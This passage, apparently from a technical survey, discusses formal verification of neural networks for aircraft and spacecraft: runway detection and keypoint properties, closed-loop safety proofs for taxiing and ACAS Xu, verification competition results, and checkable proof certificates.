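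Stability also depends on distance. Along one approach, a brightness change of 0.002 left the box stable close to the runway, but far away the guaranteed IoU fell as low as 0.34. This is at least partly because the same shift lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. The true boxes covered between 70 and 706 pixels. A box of 10 by 7 pixels that shifts by 2 pixels in both directions has an IoU of 0.40, while a box of 27 by 26 with the same shift has 0.75. Cohen and colleagues don't specify from what distance a detector should be stable or what threshold it should meet, and the property can't support a requirement until both are decided.

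In all these tests the true box stays fixed. That works for noise and lighting, but a camera movement shifts the runway in the image. A scene-level version would have to calculate the true box from the aircraft's pose and compare the predicted box with it.

#### Enclosing the runway

A predicted box can overlap the true box well and still be unsuitable for estimating pose in the second stage. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) argues that the predicted box should enclose the whole runway, because pose estimates become unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. It therefore adds a measure called intersection over area, the shared area divided by the area of the true box, which equals 1 only when the predicted box encloses the true one. A box that cuts off the far 20% of the runway can have an IoU of 0.8 and still lose two corners,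 but its intersection over area is below 1. The paper also keeps IoU, because a box the size of the whole image encloses the runway but fits it badly.

Enclosure is also much easier to verify. It requires the predicted left side to be no further right than the true left side, and so on for the other three sides, which gives four linear constraints. An engineer can add four more to limit the excess to m pixels on each side. For a true box of w by h pixels, these eight constraints guarantee that

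IoU ≥ w·h / ((w + 2m)(h + 2m))

For a 10-by-10 box and m = 1, this is 100/144, or about 0.69. A developer who needs a usable crop could therefore verify the eight constraints with an ordinary tool and also get an overlap guarantee.

#### At least one correct box

Larger detectors produce many candidate boxes, and later software chooses among them. A competition task based on the detector YOLOv2 uses images of 52 × 52 pixels. The network divides each image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in total. The property requires that, for every allowed pixel disturbance, at least one box still identifies the object with a confidence above a threshold, so a counterexample must make every box fail. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the best tool proved 66 of 72 instances, and no tool found a counterexample.

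This requirement is weak because it permits a second box, with higher confidence, around a taxiway that looks like a runway. The property covers the network's raw output, but the aircraft uses the box that the selection software picks. Cohen and colleagues list that selection step as future work. Until a verifier can handle that step, adding a requirement that no wrong box exceeds the threshold would be useful.

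### Runway corners and the aircraft's pose

The second stage finds keypoints, such as the runway's corners, from which software calculates the aircraft's pose. A common design produces one heatmap per keypoint, which scores how likely each pixel is to be that point. It then takes the pixel with the highest score. The obvious property to verify limits each keypoint's error separately, for example to 1 pixel.

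Luo and Liu argue that separate limits are needlessly strict, because the pose depends on how the errors combine. Suppose software estimates distance from the width between the left and right corners. If the true width is 40 pixels and the network measures 42, the distance estimate is about 5% too short. To guarantee a width error of at most 2 pixels with separate limits, each corner must stay within 1 pixel. But if both corners move 3 pixels to the right, the width is unchanged. With e_L and e_R for the two horizontal errors, the joint property

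−2 ≤ e_R − e_L ≤ 2

accepts this case and states what the distance calculation needs. An engineer can add further linear constraints for the sideways position, where a common shift does matter.

Luo and Liu first calculate a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for the allowed images. A mixed-integer program then looks for heatmaps in that set whose highest pixels break the joint limits. It uses a 0-or-1 variable for each pixel to mark the highest one in each heatmap, so four 64 × 64 heatmaps would need 16,384 such variables before any simplification. A solution doesn't prove the property false, because the set may contain heatmaps that no allowed image produces. In their experiments, the joint check verified a high proportion of cases and still worked at strict limits where separate checks failed.

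Earlier results for aircraft keypoints show how small the proved disturbances can be. Cohen and colleagues compare their detector with the keypoint network that Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023). The largest disturbances with proofs for every test image were:

| Disturbance | Runway detector | Keypoint network |
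|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 |
| Brightness | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The keypoint limit for white noise is about 1/400,000 of one step of an 8-bit camera, so it has no practical value, but the contrast limit is large enough to notice.

Cohen and colleagues suggest using the smaller of the two limits for the whole system, and rightly call this naive. The second network receives only the crop, and a disturbance that moves the box also changes the crop. A proof for the system would have to cover every crop that the first stage could pass on. Their combined figures for partial success may also be too high, because the two stages may fail on different images. If each stage is stable on 90% of images, both together may be stable on only 80%.

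### How closely the model matches the camera

A proof is easier when the generator can draw fewer images. The small generator that Katz and colleagues rejected never drew a centreline dash, so a proof using it would not have covered images that contain one, and nobody could have learned this from the verifier's answer. A generator-based proof therefore needs separate evidence about the generator, and recall is a reasonable start.

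Recall alone doesn't show how the steering network behaves on images that the generator misses. A Euclidean distance of 1, spread evenly over 128 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.09, and camera networks can fail at much smaller changes. One remedy is to add a pixel disturbance to every generated image and prove the property for the enlarged set, which Katz and colleagues plan to do in future work. Another is to use a limit on the steering network's slope, as for the gaps between a table's grid points. If the limit is L degrees per unit of distance and every real image lies within r of a generated one, widening each steering range by L·r on both sides covers the real images too. With L = 2 and r = 1.5, the allowance is 3 degrees, as much as a 4-metre error in the offset would cause. The generator has to be very good for the allowance to be small relative to the steering ranges.

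Whether every real image lies within r is a statistical question, and the answer should come from images that played no part in training. Katz and colleagues measured recall on the training images, which probably flatters the generator. If n independent new images all fall within r, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of images outside is below roughly

ln(1/δ) / n

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.001, this is 0.07%. At ten images per second, one image could still go uncovered every two and a half minutes.

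The calculation also assumes that the new images come from the same conditions as the flights, which is the hardest assumption to justify. The taxiing images came from one simulator and 200 metres of one runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to later work. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway images with a survey of vision-based landing, finds that studies typically rely on private data or a single simulator and rarely describe their ODD in detail. A generator trained on such data can't reproduce conditions that the data lack, however high its recall.

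Geometric models have the advantage that their assumptions are explicit. Ladner and colleagues can include uncertainty about the focal length or the size of the markings, though this enlarges the set of possible poses. They also allow for noise, up to a maximum number of wrong pixels per image. But they assume that noise never switches off pixels along the edges of the target, and snow or worn paint could do that. An engineer can test this assumption at real airports, whereas the assumptions in a trained generator are harder to test because they are spread over its weights.

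Conformal prediction, which *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies to runway bounding boxes, needs no model of the camera. The developer measures the detector's errors on a separate set of images and enlarges future boxes to cover, say, 95% of such errors. The guarantee holds only on average over images like those in the set, so the detector may still fail every time in one kind of light.

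Software can also check the model during flight. *LARD 2.0* describes a landing system that attaches calibrated uncertainties to its estimates and uses a technique from satellite navigation to monitor their consistency. The geometric method also allows a simple check. If the software discards every pose box, no pose in the model could have produced the picture, and the aircraft should stop relying on the camera. With a generator, the software could similarly measure the distance from the picture to the nearest image the generator can draw, but using a verifier to find that image may take too long between frames. Neither check catches an image that fits the model at the wrong pose, such as one of a taxiway with markings like the runway's.

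## The case for proving the whole control loop safe

A hazard assessment lists events such as a collision or a departure from the taxiway, and no single network output is such an event. Each output moves the aircraft, which changes the next input, and danger can build up over many steps. Supporters of closed-loop properties therefore want to verify the network together with the aircraft and its surroundings. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, argue that input-output properties cannot establish safety because they leave out how the aircraft responds to an advisory and what the system will advise a second later.

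A small example shows how this can go wrong. A network steers an aircraft along a taxiway whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. At each step it moves the aircraft towards the centreline by 2.1 times the current offset p, so the next offset is

p′ = p − 2.1p = −1.1p

This network would pass several sensible checks. It always steers towards the centre, it steers harder when the aircraft is further out, and a small change in its input changes its output only slightly. But an aircraft that starts 1 metre to the right is 1.1 metres to the left after one step and 1.21 metres to the right after two, and it leaves the taxiway at step 25. Limiting each correction to twice the offset would prevent this. To choose that limit, an engineer has to know how strongly the aircraft responds to steering, and that information isn't in the network's weights.

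### Reachable sets, invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one round of the loop as

s′ = s + (F(s) + B·u(s) + ε)·δ

Here, s is the state (positions, angles and speeds), F(s) is how the state changes without any command, u(s) is the network's command and B is the effect of that command. A disturbance such as wind contributes ε, and the round lasts δ seconds.

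A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given moment. The calculation starts from a set X_0 of initial states. Each later set X_(t+1) contains every state that one round can produce from a state in X_t, under any permitted disturbance. The system is safe for T rounds if none of the sets X_0 through X_T contains an unsafe state. Engineers often require every path to enter a goal region as well, and the two requirements together form a reach-avoid property.

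An invariant set is a set of states that the loop cannot leave. If it includes all the initial states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe forever, even though the verifier has checked only one round of the loop. Finding such a set can be difficult. For example, the set of all positions on the taxiway is usually not invariant, because an aircraft at the edge may be pointing outwards.

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. This number falls with each round of the control loop until the state reaches the target, so the state moves towards the target and every set V(s) ≤ c inside the verified region is invariant. Under a constant disturbance such as wind, V is guaranteed to fall only outside some zone around the target, so the proof shows only that the aircraft reaches that zone.

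| Property | What it establishes | What it needs besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | No unsafe state for T rounds | Dynamics, length of a round, disturbance limits, initial states |
| Invariant set | No unsafe state at any time | Dynamics, length of a round, disturbance limits, a candidate set |
| Lyapunov function | Return to the target, or to a zone around it | Dynamics, length of a round, disturbance limits, a candidate function |

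### From a taxiway hazard to a limit on perception error

Suppose a gentler controller corrects only a fifth of the estimated offset at each step. A camera network estimates the offset as p + d, where d is its error. The next offset is then

p′ = p − 0.2(p + d) = 0.8p − 0.2d

If the error is never larger than e in either direction, an aircraft within 10 metres of the centreline has a next offset of at most

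0.8 × 10 + 0.2e = 8 + 0.2e

With e = 1 metre the bound is 8.2 metres, so the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The same argument applies at every later step, so the 10-metre limit is invariant. With e = 12 metres the bound is 10.4 metres and the proof fails. The aircraft can actually leave the taxiway in this case, because at the right edge it can receive an estimate of 2 metres to the left, and the controller then steers it 0.4 metres further right. The bound stays within 10 metres exactly when e ≤ 10 metres, so the perception property worth proving is e ≤ 10 metres.

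That limit is much looser than a developer would probably set by looking at accuracy alone. A stricter goal needs a stricter limit. After t steps the offset is at most

e + (10 − e) × 0.8^t

With e = 1, the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline after ten steps, and its distance from the centreline keeps falling towards 1 metre. This distance, |p|, works as a Lyapunov function here because it falls whenever it exceeds e. To guarantee that the aircraft gets within 2 metres of the centreline and stays there, the developer needs an error below 2 metres.

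The limit can also vary with position. When the aircraft is 5 metres to the right, a single step could take it over the right edge only if the estimate were more than 30 metres too low. Near the edge, the margin shrinks to 10 metres, but only for errors in the dangerous direction. A developer can therefore concentrate verification on images taken near the edges.

### Collisions with the compressed ACAS Xu

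Bak and Tran applied closed-loop analysis to the ACAS Xu networks, whose ten input-output properties researchers had been checking since 2017. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors have no noise, and the aircraft follows every advisory instantly and exactly.

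Bak and Tran's method works backwards from the collision. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 small sets by relative position, heading, both speeds, the previous advisory and whether vertical separation was shrinking. For each set, a program calculated exactly where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones where the networks' advice led to the collision. The program repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of runs finite, it rounded each state to a grid before giving it to a network. The program only runs the networks, so their size and layer types hardly matter.

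Bak and Tran had set out to prove the system safe. Instead, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they replayed these encounters without rounding, the original networks also caused collisions. Three of the cases were:

- A fast intruder comes into range of a slow aircraft. The system advises a turn immediately, but the aircraft doesn't get out of the way in time.
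- An intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from its path. The system turns the aircraft back into that path.
- After more than two and a half minutes, the intruder's relative direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The advice switches from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft collide a few seconds later.

For the first case, Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range. That may not be the only remedy, because even the fastest intruder takes over 45 seconds to cover 60,760 feet. In that time, the slowest aircraft could move more than 3,000 feet sideways by turning 90 degrees at 3 degrees per second and then flying straight. The second case is the most troubling, because there would have been no collision without the system. Developers usually compare how many collisions occur in simulation with and without a system, and a good overall score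 can hide such cases.

Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe in that range, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. At speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system. The proof doesn't apply to the unrounded networks, but a developer could install the rounding in the aircraft, as the DLR team proposed for its compressed tables. The analysis also checks separation only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods for continuous time could close this gap.

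Random simulation would probably have missed many of these collisions. In 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, the average batch contained 17 collisions, and the aircraft's own speed never exceeded 452 feet per second in those collisions. The backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When vertical separation was shrinking, the average batch contained only 0.07 collisions.

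### Checking a network against a proven envelope

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid following the network through a whole encounter. They start with a control envelope, a rule that gives the permitted actions in each state. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. An engineer can use it to prove that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe for unlimited time, starting from any state in an invariant set. The network then has to satisfy only one condition:

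for every state in the invariant set, the network's action is in the envelope

This is an input-output property, but its limits come from a proof about the physical system. On the taxiway, with perfect perception, the envelope could permit any correction that leaves the next offset within 10 metres. The overcorrecting network from the start of this section fails the check because, when the aircraft is 10 metres to the right, it moves the aircraft 21 metres to the left, one metre past the opposite edge.

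For aircraft, the envelope usually contains products such as acceleration times time squared, but most verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear queries to an ordinary verifier. When the verifier returns a counterexample, the tool checks the surrounding region against the exact formula to rule out a false alarm. In the collision avoidance study, naively expanding the property could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but the tool needed about 19,000.

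The study used networks for vertical advisories, each with 270 ReLU units. The system has a separate network for each previous advisory. The study also used an envelope that earlier researchers had proved safe. It covered intruders in level flight, at relative heights of up to 8,000 feet and from 6 to 40 seconds before the near-collision. The times are for a laptop processor.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Total time | Time to first counterexample |
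|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h | 1.39 h |
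| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h | 0.53 h |

In one counterexample, the system tells the aircraft to climb, then tells it to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. A near-collision follows six seconds later. Finding every region where the network breaks the rule took most of the verification time in the unsafe cases. Developers can use these regions to retrain the network or to decide where a fallback controller should take over.

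The two safe results do not make the system safe for aircraft with those previous advisories. If the "do not climb" network advises a climb, a different network makes the next decision, and that one may be unsafe. Teuber and colleagues also excluded "clear of conflict" advisories, following the earlier work on the envelope, so the proof doesn't cover a network that wrongly reports no danger. Ruling out that error would require a separate check, for example of a required-output property. In a non-exhaustive search of cases with climbing and descending intruders, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well.

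### Certificates that an ordinary verifier can check

A verifier can also check a Lyapunov function or an invariant set directly if the dynamics are in a form it accepts. VNN-COMP 2026 included two tasks of this kind.

One benchmark concerns a two-dimensional quadrotor with a neural controller. The proposers trained a second small ReLU network to approximate the quadrotor's motion, so the check involves no trigonometric functions. Each instance asks whether the Lyapunov condition holds throughout a ring of states, c_1 < V(s) < c_2. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, proving 68 and refuting 12, within time limits averaging 27 seconds per instance. No other tool proved any of them. The proposers chose the rings at random, so the 68 proven rings may not form one connected region of stability.

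These proofs apply to the approximate dynamics. To extend them to the real quadrotor, an engineer needs a limit η on the approximation error in one round. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, it must fall by more than L·η in the approximate model to guarantee that it falls on the real quadrotor. This margin is hardest to achieve near the target, where V is nearly flat and falls very little.

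The other task, cersyve, uses a neural safety certificate, which is a trained function that marks some states as safe. The verifier checks two conditions over the entire bounded state space:

1. every marked state meets the safety constraints;
2. from every marked state, the controller leads to another marked state.

Together these two conditions make the marked states an invariant set. The task has 12 instances, for control problems with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving six and refuting six. Each control problem comes with a certificate from initial training and a fine-tuned one, which may explain the even split. A refuted certificate does not prove the controller unsafe, since the certificate may have marked the wrong states. A certificate that marks no states satisfies both conditions, so an engineer also has to check that the marked set is large enough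 to be useful.

### Spacecraft docking and taxiing

Docking suits closed-loop proofs because the motion is simple. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, a 2025 account of a space autonomy project, describes an analysis, done with Stanford researchers, of a neural controller for docking in two dimensions. The paper reports that the spacecraft eventually docks from anywhere in a bounded region around its target, and that it never docks faster than a safe speed. It also notes that such methods are limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and relatively simple dynamics.

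The usual model for docking, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, shows how simple these dynamics are. With x as the distance outwards from the Earth and y as the distance along the orbit,

x″ = 3n²x + 2n·y′ + F_x/m

y″ = −2n·x′ + F_y/m

where primes stand for rates of change, n is the orbital rate, m is the spacecraft's mass and F is the thrust. All terms are linear for a fixed mass, so a verifier can carry a set of states through the motion without approximation, and only the network introduces looseness. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses this model for a 12-kilogram spacecraft with one-second steps. A conventional controller sets the main thrust, and a neural network adds a correction. In a design like this, an engineer could prove an output bound on the correction and treat it as a disturbance of that size. The loop would then be safe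 whatever the network does within the bound.

Cameras make the problem much harder. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the vision-based case as largely open. It reports that Cai and colleagues verified the taxiing benchmark that uses an image generator in place of the camera in 2025. On a second benchmark, in which a car must brake for an obstacle, Cai and colleagues' work left 38% of the states unresolved with greyscale images. Resolving a state means either proving it safe or showing that it belongs to a region with a collision. The 2026 paper's procedure resolved all the states in the greyscale version and more than 80% of those in a colour version that nobody had verified before.

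Their procedure starts with random simulation and uses slower analyses only for the regions that remain undecided. They also replaced the image generator with a model whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. This model was more accurate than the earlier generator on new taxiing images. But the team ran its safety analysis only on the braking task, so the work has not yet produced a new safety result for aircraft.

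### Errors in the dynamics model

A closed-loop proof is only as good as its model of the aircraft. In the taxiway example, a crosswind that can push the aircraft 0.5 metres per step lowers the permitted perception error from 10 to 7.5 metres. If the taxiway is also wet and steering has only half its usual effect, the next offset is at most

0.9 × 10 + 0.1e + 0.5

and the permitted error falls to 5 metres. A developer who proved the network accurate to 7 metres would have a valid proof for a dry taxiway and an aircraft that can slide off a wet one.

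Engineers can respond by proving the property for a range of steering responses and disturbances, and comparing that range with measurements from the real aircraft. A wider range makes the proof harder to obtain, and measurements can miss rare conditions. Still, stating a disturbance limit often exposes problems that average performance hides. Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well in trials, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

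### Bounds that grow with time

Verifiers usually calculate a set that contains the reachable states and some impossible ones. Each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess can grow. In the taxiway example, suppose a verifier bounds the position and the steering correction separately. With e = 1, the position lies between −10 and 10 metres and the correction between −2.2 and 2.2. Subtracting the two ranges puts the next position between −12.2 and 12.2 metres, although the true limit is 8.2. After ten steps, the calculated limit is about 67 metres and the true one is under 2.

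The cause is the same loss of connections that weakens interval arithmetic inside a network. *Closing the Loop* describes a trade-off among existing tools. Those that carry sets forward step by step lose too much precision, while those that encode the network and the motion together in a mixed-integer program do not scale to large networks. Akinwande and colleagues keep the connections by joining several rounds into one graph, then apply branch and bound to all of it, splitting on both ReLU units and regions of the dynamics. They report significant improvements but say that leading tools still cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in practical autonomous systems.

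Tighter bounds on the network also help, since any looseness there recurs in every round. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, fit curved bounds to the part of each unit's function that its inputs can reach, then prove those bounds correct. An invariant set avoids the accumulation entirely, because the verifier has to look only one round ahead. This is a strong reason to prefer invariants for aircraft. Teuber and colleagues note that time-limited guarantees typically cover seconds rather than minutes or hours, and even a short taxi takes minutes.

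### Other aircraft

No dynamics model can predict what another pilot will do. An intruder flying at 1,000 feet per second and turning at only 1 degree per second is about 7,700 feet from its original straight path after 30 seconds. That is 15 times the 500-foot separation that Bak and Tran required, so their proof for fast aircraft doesn't cover even a gentle turn by the intruder. No proof could cover every possible manoeuvre because, as Bak and Tran point out, a faster intruder that tries to collide can succeed against any system.

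A proof therefore has to assume some limit on the intruder, such as a maximum turn rate, and radar records can show how often real traffic exceeds it. Simulations that draw manoeuvres from such records are still needed to estimate overall risk. For the neural ACAS Xu, simulations with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres put the probability of a near-collision at about 1 in 10,000, but could not show whether the noise or the system was responsible. Assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns would weaken a proof of safety, but the closed-loop search found collisions even under those assumptions, which showed that the system itself was at fault.

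### Contracts between perception and control

The taxiway calculation suggests a way to divide the work. The control engineers prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if the perception error never exceeds e. The perception engineers prove that the error never exceeds e for any position and lighting in the ODD. Each half is an assume-guarantee contract, which guarantees a result under a stated assumption, and together the two imply that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Teuber and colleagues make the same kind of split between the envelope, which covers the physics, and the network.

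This division lets existing verifiers attempt the perception half without a model of the aircraft's motion, because that half is a scene-level property of a single network. If the developers retrain the camera network, they repeat only that half. The limit e also gives the network a requirement that reviewers can trace to a hazard.

The drawback is that the control proof must allow for the worst possible error at every step. A real network might make large errors only near the centreline, where they are harmless, but a single limit would still reject it. A limit that varies with position, such as the 30 metres permitted at an offset of 5 metres, avoids some of these unnecessary rejections. Analysing the camera, network and aircraft together could avoid more, but needs much more computation.

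The perception half is also harder to establish, because no model covers every real image. Developers may be able to show only that the error exceeds e in at most one image in a million. At ten images a second, a ten-minute taxi uses 6,000 images, so the chance of breaking the contract at least once could be as high as 0.6%. If every break leads to an accident, that is far too high for a serious hazard.

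A better contract can tolerate isolated errors. An aircraft within 2 metres of the centreline can receive one estimate that is wrong by 40 metres and still be at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 metres from the centreline at the next step. If later errors stay within 1 metre, the aircraft returns to the centre. Two 40-metre errors in a row could put it 15.7 metres away, so the perception engineers would have to show that large errors do not occur in consecutive images. This is difficult to show for a camera, because glare or a misleading marking usually lasts for many images.

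## Whether verifiers scale and their proofs hold on board

All the approaches described so far assume that a verifier can finish its search and that its answer is true of the network on board. Either assumption can fail, because a verifier can run out of time, contain a bug, or correctly prove something about an idealised network that differs slightly from the one on board.

### What the leading tools can solve

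The annual verification competition best shows how verifiers scale. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. Excluding synthetic test networks, the networks ranged from 275 parameters (in the quadrotor stability task) to 138 million (the image classifier VGGNet-16). The best-performing tools run branch and bound with linear bounds on a graphics processor. The table shows the top six tools and SuperSimple, a baseline that never splits the problem into subproblems.

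| Place | Tool | Proved | Refuted | Total | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

The winner settled 94% of the instances. The baseline settled 46%, so almost half of them need no sophisticated method.

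Many tools can now prove or refute properties of small aircraft networks. Besides the ACAS Xu instances, seven tools settled all 62 instances for the Collins bearing-wear estimator, proving 45 and refuting 17. The estimator networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. A second Collins network, in the competition's extended track, has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million input values. Four tools found counterexamples for all six of its instances, so the results do not show whether these tools could prove a property of a network that large.

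### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGGNet-16, but only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers that are nearly 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow a change to only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLU units fixed. The comparison is not entirely fair. The tools had an average of 20 minutes for each VGGNet-16 instance and 100 seconds for each transformer instance. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's developers had removed the easy images. But the width of the region clearly matters. In 2017, Reluplex failed on ACAS Xu property 7, which covers every input of a network with only about 13,000 parameters.

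Training also affects whether a verifier can settle a query. For another benchmark, Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 local robustness queries, 10,000 for each of six image classifiers. The developer trained all six with methods meant to make robustness provable, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The verifier returned no result for 2,994 queries (5%), which alone used about 35 days of computing time.

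| Images and disturbance | Network | Correct | Proved robust | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

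Queries at 8/255 timed out less often than those at 2/255, even though a larger disturbance is normally harder to verify for a fixed network. This happened because the developer trained a separate network for each disturbance. Training for the larger one probably left fewer ReLU units uncertain, and it lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points. Widening the network doubled the share of unanswered queries at 2/255 but did not change it at 8/255.

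Unanswered queries can also make it unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the verifier proved 66.0% of properties for the standard network and 60.3% for the wide one. If every unanswered property were true, the wide network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%. A developer who needs an answer can divide the region further or choose a network easier to verify. If the function has a reference table, the developer can instead store the original entries for the unresolved region, as in the hybrid ACAS Xu design.

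### Wrong answers

A false proof is far more dangerous than a missing one. The competition's published totals of incorrect results combine false proofs with claimed violations that lack a valid counterexample. A false claim of a violation wastes an engineer's time but does not put an unsafe network in an aircraft. A new tool called Agate had 955 incorrect results, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

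NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on a sentence-classification task. Each incorrect result loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that it finished second of seven in 2025. A good record in one year is therefore weak evidence that a verifier's next set of answers will be right.

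The counts are also minimums, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample, and if it does, the other tool's proof is wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points.

Two benchmarks reduce this problem:

- SAT ReLU turns 100 random logic puzzles into networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution and half do not, so the right answers are known. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while CORA made one mistake and SuperSimple made 14.
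- SoundnessBench has 60 instances, some with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. The winner's only incorrect result and the other eight of NeuralSAT's came from this benchmark.

On the vision transformer task, where the correct answers are not known, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner, although it finished tenth overall. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it also gave ten incorrect results on other tasks. The developers of the transformer benchmark warn that it may not reveal unsound tools, because they removed most images with known counterexamples. The competition results therefore cannot establish whether ACT's 200 proofs are all correct.

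### A verifier written by an AI coding tool

Vibecheck, which came second, also raises a question of trust because its developers at Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines known techniques such as zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. It gave no incorrect results, unlike several tools that researchers had developed over many years.

This is good evidence that AI-written verifiers can be useful, but it does not prove that they are sound. Even if the competition could detect every mistake, zero mistakes in 3,108 answers would show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on similar queries is below about 0.1%. The same calculation applies to a tool written by hand. DO-333 requires an argument that the method is sound. For a large program that changes every year, the easiest way to supply that argument may be to check each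 answer separately.

### Proofs that a second program can check

When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it can support the answer with a proof certificate, which is a record of its reasoning. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate as a tree that copies the verifier's case splits and in which every branch ends in a contradiction.

The fuel comparator shows what a contradiction looks like. To rule out y > 1.5, the verifier again splits on the sign of x1 − x2. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the constraints include

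y − x1 + x2 = 0

x1 ≤ 1

−x2 ≤ 0

−y < −1.5

Adding all four constraints gives 0 < −0.5, which is false. The certificate for this branch only has to list a multiplier for each constraint, here 1 for all four. A checker does the addition, does the same for the case x1 < x2, and confirms that the two cases cover everything. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. In general, some multipliers are fractions, but the arithmetic is still multiplication and addition.

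*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this method for neural networks. If rounding errors led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at a branch and warns the user. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the certificate's size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units, and that even a small network's certificate can take a lot of memory to store. A general method for writing short certificates would prove that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

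*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers. Carcara, an independent program, can then check them in exact arithmetic. Carcara is much smaller than the verifier, and other researchers use it for other kinds of proof. More than 99% of PICID's certificates passed. PICID gave one unsound answer, and the certificate showed which steps could have caused it. PICID also clearly outperformed an existing neural network verifier and a general logic solver that write certificates in the same format.

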